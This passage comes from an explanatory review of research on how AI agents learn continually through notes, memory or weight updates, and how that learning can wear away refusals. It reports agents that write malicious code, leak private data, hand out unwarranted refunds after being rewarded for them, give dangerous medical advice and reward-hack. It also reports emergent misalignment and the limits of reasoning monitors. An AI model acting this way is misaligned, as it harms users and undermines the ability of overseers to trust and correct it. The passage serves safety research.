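None of these tests shows whether weight updates would have done better. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares the two approaches directly by running eight methods through the same series of stages. Most of the experiments use Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights.

| Family | Methods | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and notes | GEPA, ACE | GEPA rewrites the instructions, and ACE edits a list of lessons |
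| Supervised training | SFT, SDFT | All the weights, with SDFT also pulling the model towards its previous version |
| Reinforcement learning | GRPO, SDPO | All the weights, based on scores for the model's own answers |
| Context compression | Cartridges, In-place TTT | A trained block of keys and values, or weight changes that reset after each input |

After every stage, the researchers test the system on all the stages, including those still to come. Let R_{i,j} be its accuracy on stage j after learning stages 1 to i, with R_{0,j} for the untrained model. For K stages, two averages summarise the results:

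backward transfer = average of (R_{K,k} − R_{k,k}) over the stages before the last

forward transfer = average of (R_{k−1,k} − R_{0,k}) over the stages after the first

Suppose the refund agent learns to judge claims about kettles and then claims about shoes. If its accuracy on kettles falls from 80% after the first stage to 60% after the second, it has forgotten something, and backward transfer is −20 points. If learning about kettles raised its accuracy on shoes from 50% to 55% before it learned about shoes, forward transfer is +5 points.

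The first series moved from using software tools to financial questions and then to biology. GEPA improved by almost 40% on the financial questions, then lost nearly all of that gain while learning biology. SDFT was the only method to finish all three subjects at or above its starting level. The two compression methods stayed flat or got worse. However, GEPA never changed the model's weights, so a developer who had saved the financial prompt could reload it and recover the earlier performance.

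The next series tested whether a system could replace outdated facts without damaging others. The researchers took four snapshots of Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026 and extracted facts that had changed, plus some that hadn't. On a scale from 0 to 1, GEPA scored highest on the changed facts, reaching 0.24 in the last stage, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. GEPA's optimisation didn't include the unchanged facts, so nothing discouraged overwriting them. SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell further, from 0.30 to 0.15.

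A cleaner version of this test, in the paper's appendix, undermines part of that result. It excludes edits that only changed formatting and gives partial credit for nearly correct answers. In this version, SDFT's score on unchanged facts stayed level, but SDFT also failed to learn the new facts. Only GRPO and SDPO learned some of them, each scoring about 0.22 on the last set of changed facts, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model.

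In the third series, the models read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, year by year, and predicted whether each share price would rise over the next 30 days. GRPO did badly because random price movements often rewarded the wrong answer. GEPA and ACE also got worse at predicting later years. GEPA had filled its prompt with generic financial advice. SDFT's accuracy on later years rose from near 50% to about 62%. But each year had only 50 test reports, and tossing a coin would get 31 or more (62%) right about 6% of the time.

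The last series comes closest to an agent's daily work. In a copy of Gmail, an agent had to create a label, rename it, and then apply it to a particular email, so each step depended on the one before. Giving a frozen 32-billion-weight model a list of lessons from earlier attempts raised its success rate on three-step jobs from 32.4% to 46.5%. Supervised training on a stronger agent's successful attempts raised the 8-billion-weight model's success rate from zero to 40.0%. Both kinds of learning helped on jobs of every length, but success was low on ten-step jobs.

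According to the paper, different kinds of change require different kinds of update. The frozen systems learned quickly when the lesson fit in a few sentences, but poorly when they had to combine many weak signals. This counts against the general claim that frozen models are safer because they learn less. The models were small and had their reasoning mode switched off, and each stage of weight training usually lasted only about 16 steps, so the size of the gaps may not carry over to commercial models.

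### Notes and weights together

A developer can combine learning through prompts with learning through weight updates. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes a method that alternates between the two. A prompt optimizer called GEPA first evolves a set of four or eight prompts, using written criticism of the model's attempts. Six steps of reinforcement learning then update the model's weights while it uses those prompts, and the cycle repeats.

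Written feedback can carry much more information than a score. In one test, the model had to find a path between two points in a network, and at first it almost always failed. Training the weights alone made little progress for about 250 steps, because nearly every attempt scored zero and those scores gave no information about what to change. The combined method also used written criticism that identified where each path went wrong, and its results began to improve around step 50.

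On three harder tasks, the combined method matched the best result of weight training in between a third and about 70% of the steps, and then went on to exceed it. For a task that involved checking claims against several sources, the researchers separated the two contributions:

| | Original prompt | Evolved prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Original weights** | Not reported here | 10.6% |
| **Trained weights** | 11.6% | 21.2% |

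Here the prompts and the weights mattered about equally, and neither worked well without the other. But on a set of mathematics problems, almost all of the improvement, from 20.0% to 47.2%, came from the weights.

The combined method also left the weights closer to where they started. Tiwari and colleagues measured this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same outputs:

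drift = average of log(π_new(y) / π_old(y)) over outputs y from the new model

At equal performance, the combined method produced up to 70% less drift than weight training alone. The refund agent shows how this can happen. Raising its weight from 0.2 to 0.65 increases the chance of a refund from 0.55 to 0.66 and produces a drift of 0.024. If a note supplies half of that increase, the weight only has to reach 0.425, and the model's drift, measured without the note, is 0.006, about a quarter as much. With the note, customers still get refunds 66% of the time, so the smaller figure measures the drift of the model alone, not of the system they deal with.

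Less drift helped the model keep learning. After training on mathematics, a model that had learned only through its weights dropped to about 0% on the claim-checking task within 40 steps and stayed there. The model trained with the combined method learned the new task almost as well as a model without the mathematics training. Tiwari and colleagues say in the conference abstract that there is no good reason to restrict learning to either the context or the weights. They didn't test whether the combined method also preserves refusals better. Still, a developer who wants to keep a model close to its tested version has some reason to put part of the learning into text.

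### Knowledge that developers leave out

Withholding dangerous knowledge from a model's training may not be enough if the model can learn it from documents. The filtered models built by O'Brien and colleagues are a good test of this because they lack knowledge of one narrow area of biology but otherwise resemble ordinary models.

The filter starts with a keyword search that clears more than 90% of the documents, and a small classifier can then judge the rest. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed everything the search flagged, about 8% of the main training data. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the models did no worse on unrelated subjects.

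The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, which is extra training that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous material. The two worked about equally well at first. The researchers then trained the models further on ordinary encyclopedia articles. Circuit breaking soon stopped working, but the filtered models gained no knowledge of the withheld subject.

To test whether the models could use supplied text, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from summaries of scientific papers. They asked each question with and without the summary that contained the answer. The filtered models did well when given the summary, as did the unfiltered one. Models with circuit breaking mostly failed to use the summary, so filtering and circuit breaking complement each other. But no defence tested, alone or combined, withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned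 the model and supplied the text.

It is less certain how much this weakens the sixth guarantee in practice. Each summary contained the answer, so the models only had to find a fact and match it to a question. They also still knew the general biology concepts they needed to understand what they read. Turning a collection of documents into practical expertise is closer to the tasks in CL-bench, which were much harder for models. O'Brien and colleagues add that a person who can search for the material could usually read it without the model's help.

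The same weakness can be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could store sensitive knowledge in a separate database and connect the model to it only for trusted users. A shop could store a manual on refund fraud this way and load it only when someone from the fraud team signs in. This would fail if the agent copied parts of the manual into a notebook it also used with customers.

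## Does safe behaviour wear away as experience accumulates?

The fourth guarantee is that users cannot overwrite a frozen model's trained refusals. Several groups have measured whether agents become less safe anyway when they learn from ordinary work, without an attacker. Nearly all the agents did, whether training changed their weights or only their notes changed. It is much harder to tell from these experiments which kind of learning does more damage.

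*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) covers both frozen models with memory and models that keep training. It defines "misevolution" as an agent picking up unintended harmful behaviour as it improves itself through experience.

### Models that train on their own work

In the experiments that changed models' weights, the models produced their own training material. In a method called Absolute Zero, a single model invents coding problems and solves them, and ordinary software checks the answers. Nothing in this training concerns harmful requests. Shao and colleagues compared four models of 7 or 14 billion weights before and after the training, and all four became less safe.

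The researchers ran the training for 200 steps on two of the 7-billion-weight models. Every ten steps, they gave each model the 400 harmful requests in the HarmBench test and recorded the share of safe responses, which fell gradually. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one model's share from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its starting level.

At least two of the four were base models, which haven't yet been trained to refuse harmful requests, so they had few trained refusals to lose. Two other cases are more relevant to the fourth guarantee. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which has had that training, became less safe after learning from planning tasks in invented environments. After practising on tasks chosen to target its own failures, a smaller agent that operates a computer carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and clicked on phishing sites it had previously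 avoided.

Whether refusals weaken depends heavily on the training data. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, using only harmless data. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points. Training on Alpaca, a set of general instructions and answers, weakened refusals in every version of the seven main models. Medical exam questions never did, and maths problems did so in only one model. When asked about robbing a bank, a Llama model began explaining how to plan it after 200 training steps on Alpaca, but still refused after 200 steps on maths problems.

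To see what had changed inside the models, Cao and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the original model's internal numbers, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the user's request, it worked as well as before in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. But at the last token before the answer, the gap between harmful and harmless requests shrank to a median of 38% of its original size in versions with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the others.

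The models therefore still held the information that a request was harmful, but it had less effect on their behaviour. This counts against Knoche's suggestion that further training might move the boundary of what a model classifies as harmful, at least over 200 steps. It also suggests that the forgetting Barez describes affects the habit of refusing more than the knowledge of what to refuse. In this study, however, the researchers chose the training data, so the models weren't learning from their own use.

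### Frozen models that keep notes

Shao and colleagues ran their main memory experiment on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a frozen coding model with 480 billion weights. The model worked on 50 real software problems for three rounds, while the surrounding software summarised its attempts as notes on strategies and lessons. The researchers then gave it 160 requests for malicious code, with and without these notes. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report.

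| Result | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 159 (99.4%) | 87 (54.4%) |
| Attack succeeded | 1 (0.6%) | 33 (20.6%) |
| Neither | 0 | 40 (25.0%) |

The fourth guarantee held literally, because the weights were identical in both columns, but the notes were enough to bypass almost half of the refusals.

The two conditions differed in their prompts as well as in the notes. In both, the researchers told the model that it was a helpful coding assistant. With memory, they also told it to use the strategies to help complete the current task, which may have discouraged refusals. When they instead told the model to treat its memories as reference material and decide independently, refusals rose to 66.9% and successful attacks fell to 13.1%, but most of the gap between the two conditions remained.

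A broader study, *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found smaller declines in safety. It tested seven frozen models that had stored lessons only from harmless tasks, on simulated websites or in a simulated home. On three sets of tests, all seven models carried out harmful tasks more often with the lessons than without them, by 1.8 to 14 percentage points. On one set of browser tasks, the rate rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

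Zhao and colleagues read the cases in which a lesson had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of the lessons described how to complete a task, which made the agents more likely to act when they should have refused. Retrieving more lessons at once made the problem worse, even though each lesson was harmless on its own.

Part of the measured decline in safety came from other lessons that made the agent more competent. They corrected formatting errors that had stopped it from finishing tasks, harmful or not. These corrections accounted for 38.9% of the changed cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the simulated home, but a smaller share in most other tests. Similarly, a refund agent that can't operate the payment system can't pay a fraudster, but it could after reading a note that explains the system.

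When the agents kept adding lessons as they worked, harmful behaviour rose quickly and then mostly levelled off. None of the seven agents returned to its original level. In a further test, the researchers also let agents store their responses to harmful tasks. Storing refusals prevented much of the rise, but the agents completed fewer harmless tasks.

### Lessons or just length

Notes also make the context longer, which may make models follow their instructions less reliably. Zhao and colleagues tested this by replacing the lessons with extra descriptive instructions of the same length. The table gives the average share of harmful tasks that the five models in this test carried out.

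| Tasks | No lessons | With lessons | Padding of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 41.2% | 53.4% | 42.6% |
| Simulated home | 23.3% | 29.9% | 22.7% |

The padding had almost no effect, so the content of the lessons was responsible in this experiment. But each agent retrieved only three lessons per step, far less text than an agent might collect over several months.

*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found that larger amounts of unrelated text did make agents less safe. The researchers tested agents on OpenClaw and a similar system called SecLaw. Each of the 20 tests included a note the agent had written about a routine job, such as running a health check, that could expose passwords if followed. The researchers then added up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated notes from harmless software work. Exposures became more frequent as the memory grew in all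 seven combinations of model and system, and no agent pointed out the danger. GPT-5.4's exposure rate reached 10% on OpenClaw (two of 20 tests) and 30% on SecLaw (six of 20).

This doesn't necessarily contradict the padding result. The agents already had an unsafe note, and the added text may have made them less likely to question it. The text also wasn't entirely neutral, because it described work with configurations and services. Al-Tawaha and colleagues think it may have made handling passwords seem routine and drawn attention away from safety instructions.

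### Thousands of ordinary messages

Al-Tawaha and colleagues also studied office assistants over much longer periods. They simulated about 4,000 interactions at each of two workplaces, a medical practice and a university registrar's office, and used real emails from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. On the Enron emails, an assistant with memory made a growing number of unsafe mistakes, but so did one without memory, because the emails became more sensitive as the company approached collapse. Without that comparison, the increase could easily have been blamed on memory.

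To separate the two effects, the researchers saved a copy of each assistant's memory after every 200 interactions and put the same 40 test messages to every copy. They counted a mistake only if the assistant without memory handled the same message safely and the unsafe content came from stored material. If m is the number of such mistakes at one checkpoint, the rate is

memory-induced violation rate = m / 40

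On the simulated messages, the rate rose to between 30% and 50% for systems that searched widely through old material, but mostly stayed between 10% and 20% for a system that favoured recent messages. The upward trend largely remained when the researchers shuffled the messages, so the amount and content of the stored material mattered more than its order. These rates are higher than an office should expect, because the researchers picked test messages on which at least one memory system had already failed.

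Most of these mistakes had little to do with weakened refusals. One assistant had used two emails about two different people to write a stored summary saying that European staff received severance payments of between £15,000 and £25,000. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000. A medical assistant copied details from one diabetic patient's records into a reply to another diabetic patient. A model can keep all its trained values and still make such mistakes, so the fourth guarantee does not protect against them.

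### The collapse at round 60

Memory can also cause damage suddenly. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service desk for 100 rounds, using Qwen2.5-72B as both the agent and the customer. In each round, the agent received a request, chose an action such as explaining a policy or giving a refund, and stored the result with the customer's rating. Every ten rounds, they tested the agent on ten requests.

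The agent's behaviour stayed stable for 50 rounds, then collapsed at round 60. According to the logs, it had just granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It concluded that refunds earn high ratings and began offering them regardless of the request. The refund agent's note about a pleased customer could start the same process.

The timing of the collapse rests on little data. There were only ten test requests, so each one moves the result by ten percentage points, and the researchers report the timing for only one model in one scenario. The ratings also may not represent ordinary customers. The paper's appendix includes instructions for the simulated evaluator to give a high score only if the agent lies about a drone, so they may belong to a separate sales scenario. If the researchers used them for the customer-service runs, the agent was learning from a simulated customer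 who rewarded dishonesty.

In a second, more controlled version of the experiment, the researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a memory of three successes and three failures, and tested seven models. On average, the models behaved unsafely in 71.8% of cases with the memories and in none without them. In one medical case, past patients had liked reassurance, so Gemini 2.5 Pro told a user with a gunshot wound to take deep breaths. Because the researchers wrote the memories to be misleading, the results show how strongly slanted records can steer a frozen model, but not how often ordinary work produces such records.

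### Does each round make things worse?

*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also used misleading memories, but tested each agent over three rounds to see whether its earlier answers made its later ones worse. The memories mixed accurate entries with ones that left out a warning or generalised too far from a single success. In 108 cases users wanted advice, on subjects from health to privacy, and in 83 the agent had to complete a task with tools. Each round had a new but related question, and the agent's answer went into its memory before the next round.

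On the advice questions, the nine models gave unsafe answers 76.2% of the time on average in the first round, ranging from 49.0% for GPT-5 to 88.9% for GPT-4o. By the third round the average was 75.2%, so storing their own answers had not made the models worse overall. The average rose to 85.5% only when simulated users praised risky shortcuts and complained about cautious advice.

On the tool tasks, the average rose from 75.6% to 84.3% even without such feedback. A comparison with agents that had no memory suggests that something other than decay explains the rise. The table shows unsafe responses by Qwen3-32B.

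| Test | Memory | Round 1 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice questions | None | 50.5% | 66.7% |
| Advice questions | Misleading | 85.2% | 89.8% |
| Tool tasks | None | 78.3% | 89.2% |
| Tool tasks | Misleading | 77.1% | 89.2% |

Without memory, the agent couldn't learn anything between rounds, but its results got worse anyway, probably because the later questions were harder. The misleading memories made almost no difference on the tool tasks. They clearly increased unsafe advice, but that increase came from entries the researchers had planted.

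Giving the models web search and a tool for correcting their memories made their answers to the advice questions considerably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of unsafe answers in the first round fell from 67% to 19%. A written instruction to be critical of stored material lowered that share only to 46%.

### Tools and workflows

An agent can also store mistakes in programs it writes for itself. Shao and colleagues gave eight models 25 pairs of similar tasks. The first task in each pair led the agent to write a tool, such as one that unpacks a file archive. In the second task, using that tool carelessly could be dangerous. For example, the archive might contain a file that overwrites something elsewhere on the computer. On average, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks. About half of these failures came from a flaw in the stored tool, and the rest came from using a sound tool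 unsafely.

In another test, the researchers hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked agents to turn the copies into tools. Even the best model refused only 7.3% of the 371 samples. When told to check the project's safety first, it refused 69.0%. Both tool tests show that agents don't reliably check code before storing it for later use. They don't measure decay, because neither compares an agent with its earlier self, and this one also involves an attacker.

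Reorganising the steps of a job can also weaken refusals, even if the model and its notes stay the same. Shao and colleagues used a program that searches for better ways to organise coding work. It started with Qwen2.5-72B answering each request once. After 20 rounds, the best arrangement had the model answer three times and combined the attempts into a final answer. Refusals of requests for malicious code fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

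Simple arithmetic may explain most of this. If the final step prefers any detailed answer to a refusal, the system refuses only when all three attempts are refusals. Treating the attempts as independent, with the same chance of refusal for every request, gives

0.363³ = 0.048

This is close to the observed 5.6%. In reality some requests are much more likely than others to prompt a refusal, so the match is only approximate.

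### A search for failures

In *SEABENCH*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) compared three places where a frozen model can store its lessons: standing instructions, memory procedures, and tools or written skills. They built a simulated personal assistant with access to a fictional user's emails, calendar, finances and health records. Each of the 48 task sequences began with five learning tasks, in which users asked for things like more complete or more efficient work, and ended with five safety tests with learning switched off. The assistant received feedback on whether it had completed a task, but not on whether it had been safe.

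Each learning agent was paired with an agent that used the same model but couldn't update itself. Across three models, the learning agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests (43.9%), while the paired agents never failed. The learning agents also completed more of the test tasks (47.2% compared with 35.7%).

The zero doesn't mean that agents without learning are always safe. The researchers used software to search for tests that the learning agent failed and its partner passed. It began with tests that a non-learning agent had already passed, and rewrote each one up to five times. Suppose that learning made no difference and that each agent failed any version of a test 30% of the time by chance. In a single attempt, the probability that only the learning agent fails is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. With six versions to try, the probability of finding at least one such case is

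1 − (1 − 0.21)⁶ = 0.76

A judging model also checked whether an earlier update had contributed to each failure, which should exclude many coincidences. But the 43.9% measures how often the search succeeded, so it is weak evidence of how often an assistant would fail in normal use.

Das and colleagues also counted failures across all the versions the software tried. The learning agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 times (32.2%) and their partners 833 times (24.3%). Only the learning agent failed in 514 cases, and only its partner failed in 242. This count is better evidence that learning itself increased the risk, by about eight percentage points, because it includes the attempts that the search rejected. The percentages still aren't failure rates for ordinary use, since the software kept looking for tests on which the two agents behaved differently.

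The selected failures varied with where the agent stored its lessons. The last column shows how many harmful outputs a monitor caught in a separate test on one of the models, Kimi K2.5.

| What the agent could change | Safety failures | Harmful outputs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | 93 of 240 (38.8%) | 90.0% |
| Memory procedures | 89 of 240 (37.1%) | 88.9% |
| Tools and skills | 134 of 240 (55.8%) | 54.8% |

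Standing instructions often failed because a rule such as "always include everything" took priority over an earlier safety rule. Memory updates tended to lose the details of when information applied. With tools, the mistake went directly into working code. For example, one agent rewrote a tool so that it hid private details only when asked.

The monitor reads the reasoning that the model writes before it acts. Das and colleagues had found that 46.6% of the risks raised in the learning agents' reasoning remained unresolved, compared with 27.8% for their partners. Two classifiers flag suspicious reasoning, and a language model then checks whether the risk is still present. The monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It did worst with tools because the agent's reasoning can look harmless when the flaw is in the code the agent calls. It also needs the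 full reasoning, which xAI encrypts for Grok 4.3, one of the other models tested.

### Notes and weights compared

*Your Agent May Misevolve* doesn't show whether notes or weight updates wear away safe behaviour faster, because its experiments on each used different models, tasks and safety tests. In the weight experiments, models with 7 to 70 billion weights trained on problems they had largely invented and were tested mostly on general safety. The large drop in the memory experiments came from a 480-billion-weight model that worked on real software problems and was tested on requests for malicious code. These differences could also explain why one decline was gradual and the other a sudden collapse.

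Zhao and colleagues used three of the same models as Cao and colleagues. The table shows the share of harmful requests or tasks that each model carried out before and after learning. The range covers the 15 versions of each model that Cao and colleagues fine-tuned with adapters.

| Model | Harmful chat requests, fine-tuned weights | Harmful browser tasks, lessons in memory |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% → 1.4–33.7% | 65% → 77% |
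| Qwen3-14B | 1.4% → 0.7–35.8% | 62% → 73% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% → 0.3–21.9% | 62% → 76% |

The largest increases came from fine-tuning, but some fine-tuned versions became slightly safer. The starting points are also too far apart for a fair comparison. Before learning anything, these models refused almost every harmful request in a chat but carried out most harmful tasks as browser agents. One group of models also learned from other people's examples, while the other used lessons from its own work.

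No published study seems to have given one model the same experience through memory and through weight updates, and then measured its safety. Mirtaheri and colleagues gave one model the same tasks both ways, but measured ability. *Learning What to Remember and What to Internalize in LLM Self-Evolution* (2026) combines the two methods in a single agent. It argues that weight updates can give an agent more stable routines, while a small editable memory can handle everyday changes without costly training. This argument is about how well agents learn, and leaves open how each method affects their refusals.

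A fair test could start with a model that reliably refuses harmful requests and have it complete 1,000 harmless tasks. One copy would keep lessons from those tasks in a notebook, and another would train an adapter on the same records. A third would get neutral text as long as the notebook, to measure the effect of length. Apart from the notes, all the copies would need the same instructions, a control that the experiment with the 480-billion-weight model lacked. Researchers would then compare the notebook and adapter copies at points where they were equally good at new harmless tasks. Otherwise, whichever method improved the agent more would probably look more dangerous, because a more capable agent can finish more of the harmful tasks it attempts.

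## Do bad examples and bad incentives work as strongly through context as through training?

Ordinary work can weaken an agent's refusals whether it learns through notes or through its weights. Other lessons are bad from the start, such as examples of harmful answers or a reward that favours the wrong behaviour. Researchers have tested both on models in training and on frozen models. If these lessons do as much damage in context as in training, freezing the weights gives little protection against them.

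### Insecure code in the training data

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without being asked to and without telling the user. The models then misbehaved on a range of subjects unrelated to programming, praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this effect "emergent misalignment".

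The effect depended on what users in the training data had asked for. In another version of the data, they asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security course. The assistant gave the same answers, but models trained on this version showed no broad misalignment. The researchers suggested that this was because the request gave the assistant an innocent reason to write insecure code.

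Developers rarely train on bad data alone, so Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the mixture and asked eight general questions, such as how to make a quick buck. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%. They then repeated the questions with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which made the prompts look more like the training data. GPT-4o's rate rose to 25.0% and GPT-4.1's to 43.3%. Cutting the insecure code to 20% of the mixture lowered these rates only to 22.3% and 31.2%. Nearly all of these models would have passed a safety test that used only ordinary questions.

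The cue can also be an everyday topic. In another experiment, the training data consisted of recipes, and the only harmful ones were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. When these made up 20% of the recipes, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, but never to a user who was bored on a road trip.

The request for teaching material also gave less protection than it had seemed to. GPT-4.1 models trained on that data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the questions included similar wording about preparing a class. The wording had little effect on GPT-4o (0.3%).

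### Reckless answers in the prompt

Nikita Afonin and colleagues reported later in 2025 that examples in the context can also cause emergent misalignment, with no change to the weights. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied when this happens. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight questions with reckless answers about either investing or extreme sports, followed by a new question. Across 64 test questions, 30.6% of its answers were misaligned with the investing examples and 32.3% with the sports examples. Some of the test questions involved subjects such as money or physical danger, but the rates were almost as high (28.6% and 31.4%) on the 35 that didn't. In a further test with new questions, the model told a user who felt isolated after moving abroad to cut off all communication with friends and family back home.

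The effect depends on presenting the answers as behaviour to continue. When the same reckless answers appeared as excerpts from documents, fewer than 1% of Gemini's responses were misaligned. Adding an instruction to imitate the documents raised the rate for investing from 0% to 68.0%. With the same instruction, the rate stayed at 0% when the documents contained sensible advice, so the instruction was harmless by itself. A description of a misaligned persona, without any examples, produced a similar rate (68.8%). The examples may therefore have brought out behaviour Gemini was already capable of, rather than taught it anything new.

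An agent's notes usually reach the model as documents or tool output, which should make them less dangerous than examples, though how much less depends on the model. Liu and colleagues placed the reckless investing answers either in the model's own earlier turns or in tool output, then asked it to continue the pattern. Gemini's rate was 52.4% with its own turns and 44.8% with tool output, while Grok 4.1's rates were 35.2% and 1.0%. A memory system that replays transcripts of past work, or tells the agent to carry on as before, is closer to the dangerous case than one that supplies notes for reference. The coding agent tested by Shao and colleagues refused more often when its instructions described its memories as reference material.

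### The two routes side by side

The table compares broad misalignment after learning from examples. In the last row's experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained models on answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. These answers all used the same unusual format, and the rate is for test questions that asked for that format.

| Route | Model | Bad examples | Misaligned answers |
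|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 on investing | 30.6% |
| Context | Grok 4.1 | 8 on investing | 10.9% |
| Context | Kimi K2.5 | 8 on investing | 1.6% |
| Context | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.5 | 8 on investing | 0% |
| Weights | GPT-4o | Insecure code, 90% of the data | Under 0.4%, or 25.0% with the Python cue |
| Weights | GPT-4.1 | Insecure code, 90% of the data | Under 2.1%, or 43.3% with the Python cue |
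| Weights | GPT-4.1 | 90 answers matching Hitler's life, among 3,000 harmless ones | 11% with the format cue |

The table doesn't show which route is stronger, because no model appears under both and the examples and questions also differ. The zeros are uncertain too, because each comes from only 32 answers. A model with a true rate of 9% would give no misaligned answers out of 32 about one time in twenty.

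Results for open-weight models suggest that training may affect them more strongly than context does. In tests of several Qwen and Mistral models, Liu and colleagues found no consistent effect from examples in context, even with 128 of them. Most of these models refused or became incoherent. Fine-tuning can change similar models substantially with much milder material. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), researchers trained Qwen and Llama models on behaviour that was appropriate in its original setting but wrong in another. Misaligned responses rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1% on gender equality, and from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2% on privacy. The two sets of experiments used different tests, so comparing them gives weak evidence at best. The fine-tuning results also show that checking each training example separately, as a developer might do with feedback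 from live use, can miss the problem.

Bad examples take less material to work through context than through training. Two investing examples affected Gemini about as strongly as eight, with rates of 40.6% and 39.7%. With more examples, the rate eventually fell, to 9.4% with 32 and 7.8% with 64, as the model refused more often. This comparison used only one set of examples, so the choice of examples or the length of the prompt may explain part of the fall. In training, by contrast, a larger share of insecure code generally produced more misalignment when the cue was present, although answers to some individual questions showed the opposite pattern.

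Bad examples can affect a model's behavior on unrelated subjects whether they come through context or training. But a frozen model needs the examples in every prompt, while a fine-tuned model needs at most a cue, which an innocent user could supply by accident.

Context and training differ most once the bad examples are gone. Removing them from the prompt fully restores the frozen model. Dubiński and colleagues tried to repair a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code by training it further on 10,000 helpful, harmless conversations. Its answers to ordinary questions became almost entirely normal, but with the Python cue, 0.41% were still misaligned, about ten times the rate without it. Before any fine-tuning, the model's rate was 0%.

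Fixing the behavior through the context was quicker. When a user's message contained the reckless investing answers and an order to continue them, 53.3% of Gemini's answers were misaligned. After Liu and colleagues added a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) telling the model to treat the material as untrusted evidence, none of the next 105 answers was misaligned. The fix lasts only as long as the instruction stays in the context, and the researchers didn't test it against attackers who adapt to it.

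Measurements of how long trained misalignment lasts can also mislead. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to erase the effect of bad training almost immediately, largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. After the lengths were evened out, further training could repeatedly push the models into misalignment and back out.

### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

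A habit can also spread when nobody has trained the model on bad examples. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins frequently in their metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. Staff later traced the habit to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. Responses in this style made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common in them as in other responses.

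The personality's instructions called for playful language, which explains some of this, but the rest came from training. OpenAI had used a reward to encourage the Nerdy style, and in 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the reward was higher for answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins than for other answers to the same problem. The company applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were in the context. But as mentions of these creatures became more common in Nerdy answers, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without those instructions. OpenAI then used some of the model's outputs as examples in later training, which reinforced the habit.

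Pacchiardi and colleagues classify the goblins and emergent misalignment as the same kind of failure, in which changing one tendency unintentionally changes another. An instruction to be nerdy affects only the sessions that contain it, but the reward for being nerdy also changed behavior in sessions without that instruction.

The habit also outlasted the reward. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. That model never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them in Codex, its coding product, and published a command that removes the instruction for users who want them back.

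### Optimising without gradients

The Nerdy reward worked through gradient steps, but a score can also push a frozen model in the wrong direction when the model produces something, receives a score and tries again. Reward hacking means raising a score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. Researchers call it in-context reward hacking when it happens through text, with the weights unchanged.

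In 2024, Alexander Pan and colleagues had a model repeatedly revise social media posts to make them more engaging. As the engagement score rose, the posts also became more toxic. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), a separate group led by Jane Pan studied a case in which the score itself became wrong. For five rounds, one copy of a model edited college application essays while another graded them and suggested improvements. Human graders scored the same essays using the same written criteria.

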